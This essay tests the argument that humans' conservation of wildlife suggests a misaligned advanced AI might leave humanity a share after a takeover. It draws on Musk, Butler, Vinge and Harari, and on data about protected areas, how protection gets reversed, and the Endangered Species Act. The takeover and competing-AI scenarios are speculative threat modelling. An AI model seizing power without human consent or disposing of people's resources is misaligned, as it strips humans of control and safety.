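# Human conservation of wildlife as an analogy for AI sparing humanity a share

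## The argument from conservation

Humans decide what happens to most other large animals. They clear forest for farmland, but they also deliberately leave some standing. Governments set aside parks, ban the killing of rare species and pay wardens to guard them, though the animals can neither vote nor bargain. Writers who expect machines to overtake humans have looked to this record since the nineteenth century because it is an observed case of a much stronger party living beside a weaker one. Some of them take comfort from it, reasoning that if humans leave something for chimpanzees, an artificial intelligence far more capable than humans might leave something for people.

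Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and founder of the AI company xAI, put the inference most plainly in April 2023, when he told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that humanity could decide to hunt down and kill every chimpanzee. "We're actually glad that they exist, and we aspire to protect their habitats," he added, as Vatsa reported in *Elon Musk Plans New AI Platform to Save Humanity from ‘Annihilation’*. Musk was explaining why he wanted to build a new chatbot. Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023) reported his reasoning that an AI that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it. Fox News quoted him from the same interview as saying that AI has the potential for "civilizational destruction", which he called perhaps small but not trivial.

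Musk's remark concerns *advanced AI*, meaning AI systems that together outperform humans at nearly all work and could control most of the economy. Such systems might be *misaligned*, meaning that their aims differ from those their makers intended. In a *takeover*, misaligned AI gains effectively all power without human consent. The weaker party's *share* is the fraction of total resources (land, energy, output) left for its use. A *reserve* is a place or stock of resources that the stronger party leaves unused for the weaker party's sake. A forest that people have not yet logged adds to the chimpanzees' share, but it is a reserve only if people are leaving it unlogged for the chimpanzees' sake.

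### The premises

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Humans hold overwhelming power over wildlife.
2. Humans still reserve a share of the world's resources for it.
3. Advanced AI would stand to humans roughly as humans stand to wildlife.
4. A small share would be enough for humans to live well on.
5. So advanced AI would probably leave humans enough.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, that humans have power over other species. The land that people and their livestock occupy supports it, as do the species that people have exterminated. But those extinctions also weaken the argument, because they are evidence against the claim that humans use this power with restraint.

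The evidence for the second premise is protected areas, endangered-species laws, animal welfare rules and conservation budgets. Both the size and the durability of these protections matter, because a park that the next government abolishes is worth much less to the animals than one that lasts. The word "wildlife" is also ambiguous, since it can mean species or individual animals. A law can keep a species going while people shoot, cage or move its members. Someone who hopes AI will keep a reserve for humans presumably wants more than for some humans to survive.

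The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which nobody can check by observation. The premise combines a claim about power with a claim about behaviour, and the claim about behaviour is harder to establish. It depends partly on whether AI would have any motive to spare humans. Paul Christiano's "small kindness" is one proposed motive, the idea that an AI might care slightly about what existing weak agents want. The economics of leaving resources idle while others compete for them is also relevant, as are the things humans have and wildlife lacks, such as speech, property and a role in building the stronger party.

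The fourth premise, which we can grant for the sake of argument, is that an economy run by advanced AI could be so large that a thousandth of it would exceed everything humans produce today.

Even then, the conclusion follows less smoothly than the list suggests, because humans have treated different species very differently. They fence off land for some and have wiped out others, often without meaning to. Humanity would be a single species, so humans' average generosity towards wildlife is weaker evidence than it seems that humanity would be among the favoured ones.

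### Two settings

The argument means different things depending on how AI comes to hold so much of the economy.

In one setting, AI has taken over and alone decides what humans get. Title deeds, votes and contracts count only as far as the AI allows. Chimpanzees are in a similar position. They have never owned their forests in any sense that a logging company had to respect, and they keep only the land that people decide to leave them. In this setting, what humans keep depends entirely on whether the AI has a reason to leave them something and on how much it gives up by doing so.

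In the other setting, humans still own land, company shares and government bonds, and they live on the returns from an economy in which AI does nearly all the work. But AI also runs the banks that pay dividends and the courts that enforce contracts, and humans depend on those institutions to keep honouring their claims. In a 2026 interview with Musk, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised something like this as one possible goal, asking whether people should aim for "trade but no control".

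Wildlife is a poorer guide to this second case, because animals have no claims that anyone could honour or violate. Human history may be a better guide. In *Homo Deus*, the transcript of a talk at the Carnegie Council (Harari and Myers, 2017), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that states invested in the health and schooling of ordinary people because they needed them as soldiers and workers. Even Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union built hospitals and schools for this reason, he said, not out of kindness. Once machines can fight and work, that incentive disappears. The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge had already repeated a joke by the engineer Eric Drexler that, with nanotechnology, governments might decide they no longer needed citizens.

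Harari's own examples count against the simple view that states only look after people they need. He said he was not so worried about the Swedes, whose government would probably tax the big companies and pay everyone a basic income, out of long habit as a welfare state. He was worried about textile workers in Bangladesh, who would have no control over taxes that Washington might raise on Google and Amazon. On the simple view, Swedes without work would be in the same trouble as Bangladeshis. So Harari allows that an institution can go on paying people, at least its own members, after its original reason for doing so no longer applies. It remains unclear how long this would last if humans still owned things but had nothing left to offer.

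People who lose control could end up in more than one of these settings. According to a summary of The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), Musk expects humans to no longer be in control in ten years. That could happen through a takeover, or because people willingly let AI run their institutions while keeping their titles to property. Musk treated the matter as open in 2023, when he asked in the Carlson interview whether humanity would control its destiny (Bateman, 2023).

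### How to test the analogy

An argument by analogy applies a result from a known case to an unknown one. Testing it means asking whether the precedent is real, whether its cause would be present in the unknown case, and whether the differences between the cases affect the outcome.

The strength of the conservation precedent depends on whether legal protections restrain people in practice. A government can designate a park and still allow mining inside it, or protect a species by law and exempt a dam that would flood its habitat. If most conservation turns out to be like this, it gives little reason to expect that AI would spare humanity a share.

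The cause is harder to identify, because one reserve can have several. If people protect chimpanzees because chimpanzees' faces stir a sympathy that evolved for human infants, an AI would need some counterpart to that sympathy, which intelligence alone doesn't guarantee. If people protect the forest because it brings in tourists, humans would have to be worth visiting or useful to an AI in some other way. If the forest stands mainly because the soil is poor and nobody wants to farm it, the reserve will last only until somebody does, and its survival reflects the price of land much more than human kindness.

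Many differences between the two cases are irrelevant, such as chimpanzees having fur and people mostly lacking it. But it plausibly matters that humans are designing AI and can try to choose its aims, whereas chimpanzees did not design humans. Differences of this sort can favour the weaker party. In *Technological Singularity*, a magazine version of his essay on superhuman intelligence, Vinge (1993) observed that a creature built from scratch might turn out much more benign than one descended from "fang and talon".

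Patel put such questions to Musk in an interview. He said that humans are also trying to understand the universe, yet they are not expanding the range of the chimpanzee. Musk replied that people have made protected zones for chimpanzees and have chosen not to exterminate them. Both statements can be true, and together they describe a species that survives within boundaries set by another. When Patel asked whether that was the best case for humans, Musk said he hoped for more. He said that Grok, xAI's model, would care about expanding human civilisation, and that the Culture novels of Iain Banks were probably the closest picture of a good outcome. This hope goes beyond the precedent, because chimpanzee sanctuaries do not aim to expand the chimpanzees' reach as Musk hopes Grok would expand humanity's.

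Musk argued that an AI built to understand the universe would have reason to spare humanity, because it would be curious to see how humanity develops and because a planet with people on it is more interesting than one with only rocks. Patel answered that humans might be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into. Musk replied that getting rid of humanity would yield only a minuscule increase in the number of robots or solar cells and would destroy irreplaceable information. He conceded that these were probabilities and that an AI might not adhere to its mission at all.

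Curiosity seems the weaker of the two reasons, even in the case of chimpanzees, since interest in them has led people to keep them in laboratories as well as to found reserves. The argument that sparing humanity would take few resources is better because it doesn't depend on fondness for humans. But it only explains why a small motive might be enough, and the AI would still need to have one. Musk was also comparing humanity's patch of Earth with the resources of many star systems. For an AI that had not yet left Earth, that patch would be a much larger share of the resources available.

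An older objection is that no analogy can work here, because minds so far above ours would be unpredictable. In the 1998 debate collected as *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, one contributor accepted that people might be like ants to such an intelligence, but replied that ants can still predict some of what humans do. This seems right, but it is a reason to trust coarse predictions, such as that a powerful AI will use nearby resources, more than detailed ones about whether it will leave a particular corner alone.

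### Butler, Vinge and Harari

Samuel Butler made the comparison in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that the *Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed on 13 June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species* was published. He later drew on the idea for his novel *Erewhon*. The letter describes machines as a new kind of life that will come to rule over people. Butler predicts that man will then be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. Man will continue to exist and even improve, and will probably be better off tamed than in his present wild state. His reason is that people, on the whole, treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep "with great kindness".

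The mention of cattle and sheep in that sentence seems ironic, but the reasoning also deserves a serious look because it rests on usefulness. People feed a horse that pulls a plough and a sheep that gives wool and mutton. In 1863 every machine needed someone to stoke, oil and mend it, so a race of ruling machines would have had a similar reason to keep its humans in good health. Advanced AI, as defined above, would do nearly all work better than people could, so Butler's reasoning would no longer support his conclusion that the machines would treat people kindly.

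Vinge (1993) took up the comparison 130 years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. He predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He rejected the idea that such a machine would be humanity's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". He considered human extinction possible, though perhaps not the most frightening outcome, and asked readers to think of "the different ways we relate to animals".

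Vinge thought some of the cruder physical abuses implausible, and instead of parks he imagined a world with plenty of jobs for minds of about human ability, embedded in larger systems. Some would only process signals. Others would be very like people, but with a single-minded dedication that would count as madness today. These might not be flesh-and-blood humans, only the nearest thing left to them. Vinge's worry is therefore about what a stronger mind does with weaker ones it finds useful, which makes it a pessimistic counterpart to Butler's view. On the other side, he offered little beyond I. J. Good's rule that we should treat our inferiors as we would want our superiors to treat us, and he remarked that most of his friends did not believe in it.

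Harari popularized the warning in his book *Homo Deus*. He wrote that anyone who wants to know how super-intelligent cyborgs might treat ordinary people had better start with how humans treat their less intelligent animal cousins. He admitted that the analogy was imperfect but defended it as the best archetype that people can observe "rather than just imagine". A cyborg is an engineered descendant of humans, so it might inherit human habits, good and bad, more directly than an AI would. The book also asks whether it would be acceptable for an artificial intelligence to exploit and even kill humans for its own needs. In his notes on the book, the writer Derek Sivers copied out Harari's related guess that people may have grown so interested in the fate of "lower life forms" because they are about to become one.

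A hostile review, spiked's *Homo Deus* (2016), attributed the prediction to Harari's veganism, which may explain why he made the comparison but does not show that it is wrong. Calum Chace made a better objection in *Week One*, the first part of a review of the book. He complained that Harari never explains why super-intelligent beings would follow the same logic, or lack of logic, as humans do. This is the question about causes again, and it applies equally to Musk, because his gladness about chimpanzees is evidence only of how people feel.

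These writers also had different animals in mind. Butler was thinking of working animals and livestock. Harari's passage comes within a long case for vegetarianism, so farm animals are part of its context, while Musk chose a wild ape in a protected forest. An AI that had no use for human labour would have little reason to keep people as a farmer keeps sheep. Among these examples, the wild animal on land that humans could use for something else is the closest parallel to a party that is both powerless and unneeded.

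## Protected areas

Humans deliberately leave room for wild animals mainly through protected areas, which are areas of land or sea that the law dedicates to conserving nature. Protected Planet's *Discover the world's protected and conserved areas*, which draws on a United Nations database, listed more than 310,000 of them in August 2026, covering over a sixth of the world's land. Only some are reserves in the sense defined earlier, places that people leave unused for the animals' sake. People farm, fish and mine in many protected areas, and many others lie where nobody had much use for the land. The figures therefore support the premise that humans reserve a share of the world for wildlife less strongly than they seem to.

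### From proposal to park

A protected area starts as a proposal, often from a government agency, a conservation group or the people who live there. A parliament, minister or president then designates the area, which fixes its boundary and legal status. The government writes rules about what people may do inside, but it does not always pay for wardens to enforce them.

Conservation can also come before official status. On Rarotonga, in the Cook Islands, three landowning tribes began to conserve 1.55 square kilometres of lowland forest in 1996, largely to protect the kākerōri, a native flycatcher. According to Protected Planet (2024), a national workshop identified the site in 2023, the tribes and the government checked it against international criteria, and the chiefs signed their consent. The area received official status on 22 May 2024, 28 years after conservation began, and only then counted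 toward the world total. Some of the recent growth in coverage comes from governments registering conservation that already existed.

The Rarotonga forest counts as an "other effective area-based conservation measure", a label governments defined in 2018 for places that conserve nature in practice, whatever their main purpose. Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Global trends in conserved areas* (2026) lists land around drinking-water supplies, closed fisheries and areas the military keeps people out of as examples. Birds on an army training ground gain a share of the land as a side effect of its military use, and the army would presumably clear the site if it needed a runway. An AI might likewise leave humans alone in some region for a reason unrelated to conserving them.

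The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members are governments and conservation groups, sorts protected areas into six categories. Category I covers wilderness areas and strict nature reserves, which few people besides scientists may enter. Category II covers national parks, Category III natural monuments such as caves and waterfalls, and Category IV areas managed for a particular species or habitat. Category V covers landscapes that people have farmed or grazed for centuries. In Category VI, people may keep taking timber, fish or other products at a rate that is supposed to be sustainable. Human intervention increases from I to VI, according to *The effectiveness of global protected areas for climate change mitigation*. Under IUCN's principles, conservation takes priority over any conflicting goal in all six categories. Even so, an English national park with many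 sheep farms counts towards the world total in the same way as an island closed to visitors.

### How much humans have set aside

In 1990 protected and conserved areas covered 7.7% of the world's land and 0.4% of its sea. By June 2026 they covered 18.4% and 10.0%, according to Environment and Climate Change Canada. These percentages exclude Antarctica because the compilers cannot attribute it to any one nation.

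Governments set themselves targets of protecting 17% of land and 10% of the sea by 2020. They met the land target on time but the marine target six years late, when coverage reached 10.01%, according to IUCN's *World reaches milestone for nature* (April 2026). In December 2022, before they had met the marine target, they adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which calls for conserving at least 30% of land and 30% of the sea by 2030.

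Governments are unlikely to meet their target of protecting 30% of land and sea by the end of 2030. The *Protected Planet Report 2024* put coverage at 17.58% of land and 8.44% of the sea, and two years later the land figure had risen to only 18.45%. To reach 30% on time, governments would have to protect new land about six times as fast as they have since 2024.

The long-term trend is the most encouraging part of the record for those who find hope in the conservation analogy, because humans more than doubled the land they set aside while their population and economy were growing. The protected area should have shrunk if the stronger party always took more as it grew.

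The growth at sea is less impressive than it looks, because a few enormous sites account for most of it. Governments added about 5 million square kilometres of protected sea in the two years to April 2026. Tainui Atea, which French Polynesia designated in 2025, covers 4.5 million square kilometres on its own, according to Down To Earth's *Nearly 10% of global ocean now protected, 2% increase since 2024*. Australia also enlarged a vast reserve around Heard Island and the McDonald Islands, which are among the most remote places on Earth.

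Coverage also doesn't measure what happens inside the boundary. Protected Planet reported in 2024 that authorities had not yet put protection into effect in 21% of the designated marine area. In half of the actively managed area, fishing or other activities were destructive enough that wildlife in some places was likely to gain little or no benefit. Only 2.8% of the sea lay in areas that allow at most light extraction. *10% of the ocean is now protected* (Ocean and Coastal Futures, 2026) put that figure at about 3.3% in April 2026, a third of the total protected area.

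| Measure | Land | Sea | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All protected and conserved areas | 18.45% | 10.03% | August 2026, Protected Planet |
| Protected areas alone | 17.36% | 9.81% | August 2026, Protected Planet |
| Protected areas linked to one another | 8.52% | no measure | 2024, Protected Planet |
| Protection in operation | no measure | 5.7% | 2024, Protected Planet |
| Little or no extraction allowed | no measure | about 3.3% | April 2026, Ocean and Coastal Futures |
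| Someone has assessed the management | 4.78% | 1.26% | 2024, Protected Planet |

The bottom row covers protected areas whose management has been assessed, whatever the result. The low figures therefore show how little is known about the management of most protected areas, and don't imply that it is poor. IUCN also certifies areas that it judges to be well run, and by 2024 its list had 87 sites in 18 countries.

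### Waters that no state owns

Governments have placed 23.2% of their own waters in conserved areas but only 1.4% of international waters, according to Environment and Climate Change Canada. IUCN puts the international figure at 1.66%. International waters make up about 61% of the ocean and had ten protected areas in 2024.

Legal authority explains this better than distance does. Wardens can't easily patrol the middle of the Pacific, but Australia has protected the similarly remote waters around Heard Island, where it has the authority to do so. A coastal state can close the sea to everyone's fishing boats out to 200 nautical miles. Beyond that line, a government can call home only its own fleet, and then its fishing industry bears the whole cost while other countries' boats catch the fish. Even a government that cares about whales or tuna has little reason to act alone.

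Governments adopted the High Seas Treaty in 2023 to try to solve this problem. It came into force on 17 January 2026, according to HAC for Nature and People, a coalition of countries that supports the 30% target. Member states can now propose protected areas in international waters. A scientific body reviews each proposal, the public and interested parties comment, and a conference of the members decides. The treaty binds only the countries that join it. Lance Morgan, president of the Marine Conservation Institute, said that getting such areas in place between 2027 and 2030 would be "probably a pretty Herculean effort".

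Governments protect their own waters at more than ten times the rate of shared waters, although the voters are the same and feelings about nature are much the same. Wanting to spare something is therefore not enough, and somebody must also be able to keep others out. A single AI that had taken over would not have this problem. But if many AI systems with different owners or aims shared power, each might be willing to leave humans a share and still take what it could, because a rival would take whatever it left.

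### Land that nobody wanted

Governments have tended to put protected areas where they conflict least with other uses. For example, protected and conserved areas cover 31% of the smallest headwater streams but less than 1% of the largest rivers, according to Protected Planet. Headwaters tend to lie in remote, high country, whereas people have built their towns along the bigger rivers downstream.

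In 2024, 17.58% of the world's land was protected, but average coverage across its different natural environments was 10.00%. The two figures would have been equal if governments had spread protection evenly, but they have protected some environments heavily and others hardly at all. About a third of the sites that biologists consider most important for the survival of species have no formal protection.

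Protected areas tend to be in remote places partly because the land there is cheap, and partly because wild animals have survived best where there are fewest people. A government that wanted to protect large herds or unbroken forest would therefore often choose remote land whatever it cost. But this bias means that the coverage figures overstate what humans have given up. The statistics count a hectare of bare mountain the same as a hectare of river valley, though the valley is valuable to a farmer and the mountain is worth nothing. If hectares were weighted by their value for other uses, the share that humans have set aside would presumably be well below 18%.

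Humans live mostly on coasts, plains and the banks of large rivers, the kinds of land they have been least willing to leave to animals. An AI that copied the human pattern of conservation would leave people whatever land it had least use for, which might be far from where they live now. But the AI's needs could differ from human needs. If it preferred deserts for their sunlight or cold regions for cooling its computers, humans could keep the land they live on, as mountain goats have kept theirs because people had little use for it.

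### Whether protection works

A protected forest may have more trees than the land around it simply because it was hard to reach. To isolate the effect of protection, researchers use a method called matching. They pair each protected area with unprotected land that has a similar location and faced similar pressure at the start, and they attribute the later difference between the two to protection.

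In *A global-level assessment of the effectiveness of protected areas*, Geldmann, Manica and colleagues (2019) compared 12,315 protected areas in 152 countries with matched land outside them. They combined population density, night-time lights and the extent of cropland into an index of human pressure, which they tracked from 1995 to 2010. Pressure rose inside protected areas in all six world regions they studied, and on average protection had not reduced it compared with the matched land.

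Pressure rose less inside protected areas than outside in Australasia, Europe, northern Asia and most of North America, but rose more inside them in the tropical regions of Latin America, Africa and Asia. The average increase inside ranged from 0.14 on the index in North America to 5.53 in tropical Asia. Farming was a large part of the problem, since cropland spread faster inside protected areas than outside across most types of vegetation, especially in grassland.

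Protected areas did better in forests. Geldmann and colleagues repeated earlier studies of forest parks in the Brazilian Amazon, Madagascar and Sumatra, and confirmed that human pressure had grown less inside the parks than on matched land outside them. Most earlier research had covered only forests, because satellites can detect tree loss, so it had probably made protected areas in general look more effective than they were.

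The study suggests that protection may sometimes make things worse because a new park can weaken the rights of the people who already live there. Those people may have been keeping outsiders away, and a distant ministry without enough wardens is a poor replacement. Local people who lose their legal livelihoods may also start taking resources illegally. The comparison may also be unfair to the parks. Planners may have protected places they knew were about to come under pressure, in which case the matched land was never in the same danger. The index also leaves out hunting, which can empty a forest of animals without reducing its tree cover.

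The researchers also found little that predicts success. Protected areas did somewhat better in countries that score highly on health, education and income, but the relationship was weak (a standardised coefficient of about 0.06). For 407 areas, the researchers also had ratings of how well they were managed, but none of those ratings appeared in the best-fitting model. Other research they cite found that parks with more staff and money do better. The small sample may partly explain the discrepancy.

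A simpler approach is to measure the condition of protected land without estimating what it would have been like without protection. In *One-third of global protected land is under intense human pressure* (2018), Jones, Venter and colleagues mapped human activity across all protected land and found 6 million square kilometres, or 32.8%, under intense pressure. The University of Queensland's *World’s protected areas being rapidly destroyed by humanity* (2018) reported that the worst damage was in heavily populated parts of Asia, Europe and Africa. Pressure had since increased in 55% of the areas that governments designated before 1992, although Jones and colleagues found the smallest increases in large areas with strict rules.

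Some of this pressure is lawful, since Category V exists for farmed landscapes. The study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the pressure would have been greater without protection. It does show that a third of the nominal share is land that humans have not left alone.

Ren, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Global mining has undermined forest conservation within and beyond protected areas*, used satellite data to measure the forest that mines destroyed between 2001 and 2020. About 11% of it, some 1,372 square kilometres, was inside protected areas, and the proportion was about 19% in the last five years. Only about 5% of the loss inside protected areas was in strictly protected ones, and about 89% was in Brazil, Venezuela, Zambia, Indonesia and Ghana.

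Part of that rise could come from how the loss was counted. Ren and colleagues counted forest loss as inside a protected area only from the year the area was created, so as governments created more of them, more mines would have fallen inside them even if miners had behaved no differently. And 1,372 square kilometres is tiny compared with the millions that governments protect. But mines go where the minerals are, so they are a fair test of whether protection holds when the land turns out to be valuable, and it has often failed.

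How much of this failure would carry over to AI depends on its cause. Many tropical parks fail because the government that created them can't control what its citizens do in a distant forest. An AI that had taken over and decided to leave humans a territory could probably enforce that decision easily. Humans would have more reason to worry if the stronger party usually changed its own mind, and governments also have a long record of reversing their own protections.

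### How governments take protection back

Conservation researchers use the acronym PADDD for a government's legal reversal of protection. It stands for protected area downgrading (loosening the rules), downsizing (shrinking the boundary), and degazettement (abolishing the area).

For *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters* (2019), Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues searched legal archives in the United States and the Amazonian countries and combined the results with existing records from elsewhere. They found 3,749 legal changes that weakened protected areas in 73 countries between 1892 and 2018. Of these, 2,705 loosened the rules, 698 shrank the protected area and 346 abolished it. Governments removed protection from about 520,000 square kilometres and loosened the rules on another 1.66 million. The total area affected, allowing for overlaps, was about the size of Mexico.

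Of the events with a known cause, 62% were linked to industry (mining, oil and gas, dams, roads, commercial farming and other large-scale development) and 28% to local people's needs and land claims. Governments later reversed 24% of the changes and compensated for 5% by protecting land elsewhere. The database has since grown to more than 4,400 events in 74 countries up to 2020, according to PADDDtracker, the website that publishes it, and the share linked to industry is almost unchanged at 61%. Protected Planet separately counted about 3,100 events up to 2021, affecting 2.68 million square kilometres, of which 2.14 million remained affected after reversals.

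The number of events is a crude measure of harm. The United States has 269 in the 2019 study, but 186 of them come from a single 2016 regulation that lets Native American tribes gather plants in national parks for traditional use, provided the effect on nature is insignificant. Few people would call that a retreat from conservation. In Bolivia, the count understates the harm. The government permits oil and gas extraction in some protected areas from the day it creates them, so later drilling there removes no legal protection and isn't counted as an event.

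The area that lost all protection over 126 years equals only about 2% of the land that governments conserve today, and they have protected far more land than they have removed from protection. This supports the optimists, but the record of losses is incomplete, because many countries' legal records are closed to researchers, and closer searches tend to find more losses. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, governments have at some point weakened, shrunk or abolished 43% of protected areas on land, and in Australia 20%.

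The system is also very young. Environment and Climate Change Canada calculates that more than half of the area governments now conserve has gained that status since 2010, so most of it has been protected for less than two decades. That is too short a record to show whether human protections last for centuries, the sort of period humans would care about if they depended on such protection themselves.

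The oldest parks are an imperfect guide, but their history shows that legal protection can be reversed. In 1905, when Yosemite was still a new national park, the US Congress cut it by 30% to allow logging and mining. In Alaska, supporters of drilling for oil and gas in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge put forward 114 failed proposals over 30 years before Congress approved drilling in 2017. Opponents of this sort of protection need to win only one vote to remove it, though a later government can restore it. President Trump cut the Bears Ears monument in Utah by 85% in 2017, and President Biden restored it in 2021. But a later government can't replace a felled forest or a mined ore deposit as easily as it can redraw a boundary.

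Governments also tend to withdraw protection from many places at once. In the 2019 study, 89% of events came from legal acts that affected several protected areas. In 2010 the governor of Rondônia, in Brazil, abolished ten conservation areas and weakened or shrank four more so that the Jirau hydroelectric dam could go ahead. In 2006 the Congolese government granted an oil concession that overlapped Virunga National Park. Exploration there stopped in 2014, but a year later a new law allowed it in every protected area in the country. Having many parks therefore provides less security than it seems to when one authority can change them all. Humans under a single dominant AI would be in the same position, however many separate territories it had left them.

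A recent American case shows how such a loss can leave the official coverage figures unchanged. The United States has four large marine national monuments in the Pacific, which until recently ranked among the most strictly protected waters in the world. The government then decided to downgrade them by letting commercial fishing boats in. Morgan estimated that the decisions could reduce the strictly protected part of the ocean by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, Ocean and Coastal Futures reported in April 2026. That is between a seventh and about a fifth of all strictly protected ocean. The estimate assumes that the decisions survive the legal challenges they faced. If they do, the four monuments will presumably remain designated as protected areas, and the official figure for protected sea will still be about 10%.

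## Endangered-species law

Endangered-species laws protect particular animals wherever they live, even on land that people badly want for other uses, whereas a park protects only the wildlife inside its boundary, and only while that boundary stays in place. As first written, the US Endangered Species Act of 1973 banned almost anything that would harm a listed species, with hardly any allowance for cost. Its history shows how well such protection lasts once it becomes expensive or inconvenient.

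### What the Act forbids

The Act covers only species that the government has officially listed as "endangered" or "threatened" with extinction. The Fish and Wildlife Service is responsible for most of them, and the National Marine Fisheries Service for those in the sea. Baldwin (2001), in *The Endangered Species Act*, explained that listing a species as endangered makes it illegal to kill or harm its members without a permit or an exemption.

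Section 7 of the Act requires federal agencies to make sure that nothing they do, fund or license is likely to jeopardise the continued existence of a listed species, or to ruin habitat the government has designated as critical to it. This also affects private businesses, because many large projects need a federal permit or loan.

Under the Endangered Species Act, an agency whose project might affect a listed species must consult one of the two wildlife services, whose biologists write a "biological opinion". If they find that the project would jeopardize the species, they look for a "reasonable and prudent alternative", such as doing the work in another season or on a smaller scale. Agencies usually accept the changes, and almost every project then goes ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Act (ESA)*, a 2017 guide for members of Congress.

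Section 9 applies to everyone, including private landowners. It forbids the "take" of endangered wildlife, which covers killing, wounding, trapping, harassing and harming. Offenders can go to prison, and private citizens can sue them even when no federal agency is involved, as the National Law Review's *FWS, NMFS Rescind Longstanding ‘Harm’ Regulatory Definition* (2026) noted.

Even at full strength, Section 7 protects species rather than individual animals. When the biologists approve a project, they estimate how many animals it will kill or injure by accident, and the Act permits that many deaths and injuries. An AI that followed a rule like this would be allowed to kill some people in the course of its work, as long as it did not wipe out humanity.

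### The Tellico Dam

In the 1970s the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency, was building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River. The reservoir would have flooded the only known home of the snail darter, a three-inch fish. Opponents sued under Section 7, and the courts halted construction when the dam was largely complete.

The Supreme Court upheld that decision in June 1978, in *TVA v. Hill*. The judges acknowledged that stopping the dam would sacrifice its benefits and many millions of dollars of public money. But Congress had omitted from the 1973 Act the qualifying language found in earlier endangered-species laws, and the Court concluded that it meant to halt extinctions "whatever the cost". Congressional committees had said that TVA should finish the dam regardless, but the Court ruled that the wording of Section 7 "admits of no exception".

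The ruling is about as encouraging as the conservation precedent gets, since it stopped a nearly finished dam to protect an obscure fish with no known use. But it only enforced what Congress had written, and before the end of the year Congress amended the law to create the Endangered Species Committee, a panel of senior officials that can exempt a project from Section 7. People call it the "God Squad" because it can allow a species to die out.

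The committee has six federal members, among them the secretaries of the interior and agriculture, plus one person from each affected state. To grant an ordinary exemption, it must find that the project has no reasonable and prudent alternative, that the project is in the public interest, and that its benefits "clearly outweigh" those of any course that would spare the species. The applicant must then pay for measures that reduce the damage.

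Congress gave the new committee 90 days to rule on two projects, including Tellico. On 23 January 1979 all seven members voted to refuse the dam an exemption (Department of the Interior, *Endangered Species Committee Completes Report on Grayrocks and Tellico*, 1979). TVA had drawn up an alternative plan to remove part of the dam, let the river run free and develop the valley around it. The committee's staff found that the two plans had comparable costs and benefits, so the dam's benefits did not clearly outweigh the alternative's.

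Charles Schultze, the president's chief economic adviser, proposed the refusal. He said that although the dam was 95% complete, its benefits would not cover the cost of finishing it. *The 1978 Amendments to the Endangered Species Act*, an analysis written soon afterwards, concluded that the decision owed more to economics than to concern for the fish. The refusal is poor evidence of generosity because the committee gave up very little by sparing the snail darter.

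Supporters of the dam went back to Congress and, without any discussion, slipped a clause into the House version of an energy and water funding bill. The clause exempted Tellico from the Endangered Species Act and every other federal law. The Senate voted 53 to 45 on 17 July 1979 to remove it, according to the *1979 Scorecard Vote* (1979) of the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental campaign group. But the Senate accepted the clause in a later vote. President Carter's administration had opposed the exemption, but the League noted that he signed the bill.

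The snail darter had won in the Supreme Court, in the committee and once in the Senate, and then lost its protection to a clause in a spending bill. The Arctic refuge later lost its protection from drilling in much the same way. Tellico is more discouraging because Congress overrode the Act for a dam with little or no net benefit. The League reported that the government's own auditors had found the dam would cost more than it was worth. This weakens the argument that a rich enough AI might have no reason to sacrifice humans, because that argument assumes humans give up protected wildlife only for large gains.

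Some of the fish's defenders also had other reasons to oppose the dam, which would drive hundreds of small farmers off their land. The Congressional Research Service observed that disputes under the Act are rarely about the species alone. More often the parties have been fighting for years over a river or a forest, and the animal's protected status gives one side a legal argument. Some of the Act's victories may therefore reflect human disagreements over land more than concern for the species living there.

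### Earlier exemptions

The other project before the committee in January 1979 was Grayrocks, a dam in Wyoming that would provide cooling water for a coal-fired power station. It threatened to lower the Platte River downstream in Nebraska, where whooping cranes stop on migration. Only about 115 whooping cranes were left in the wild. Nebraska and two environmental groups had already won a court order against the dam and then settled with its builders. The builders agreed to limit their water use, release water at certain times of year and set up a $7.5 million trust fund for the cranes' habitat.

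The committee exempted Grayrocks on condition that the builders carry out the measures in the settlement, whatever happened to the settlement itself. This turned a private bargain into a legal requirement. The cranes did quite well as a result, but only because Nebraska and the environmental groups had first stopped the dam in court and so had something to bargain with.

The committee granted its second exemption in 1992, for timber sales in Oregon forests where the northern spotted owl lived. The government withdrew the request for the exemption after opponents challenged it in court, according to *The God Squad from Hell*, by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. *Gulf environmental groups sue Trump administration over decision*, by the environmental law group Earthjustice, instead says the courts overturned the exemption.

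Press reports in 2026 gave different numbers of past exemptions. Brown (2026), in *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling*, counted two, while KIOS's *U.S. exempts oil industry from protecting Gulf animals, for 'national security'* (2026) reported that only one had ever taken effect. Both are right, because the committee had granted two exemptions and only the one for Grayrocks had stayed in force. Reports that the committee had met three times before seem to count projects rather than meetings, since it decided Tellico and Grayrocks on the same day.

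Until 2017 only six applicants had sought an exemption, and three of those cases ended before the committee reached a decision. This record counts in the Act's favour, because thousands of officials and companies must have found the rules annoying at some time, yet almost none tried to escape them this way. But the usual compromise demanded little of them, so the record doesn't show that they would have obeyed if compliance had been much harder.

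### The 2026 exemption for Gulf oil

On 31 March 2026 the Endangered Species Committee met for the first time in more than thirty years and, in 15 minutes, exempted all federally regulated oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had written to the committee's chairman on 13 March that an exemption was necessary for national security, a ground nobody had used before.

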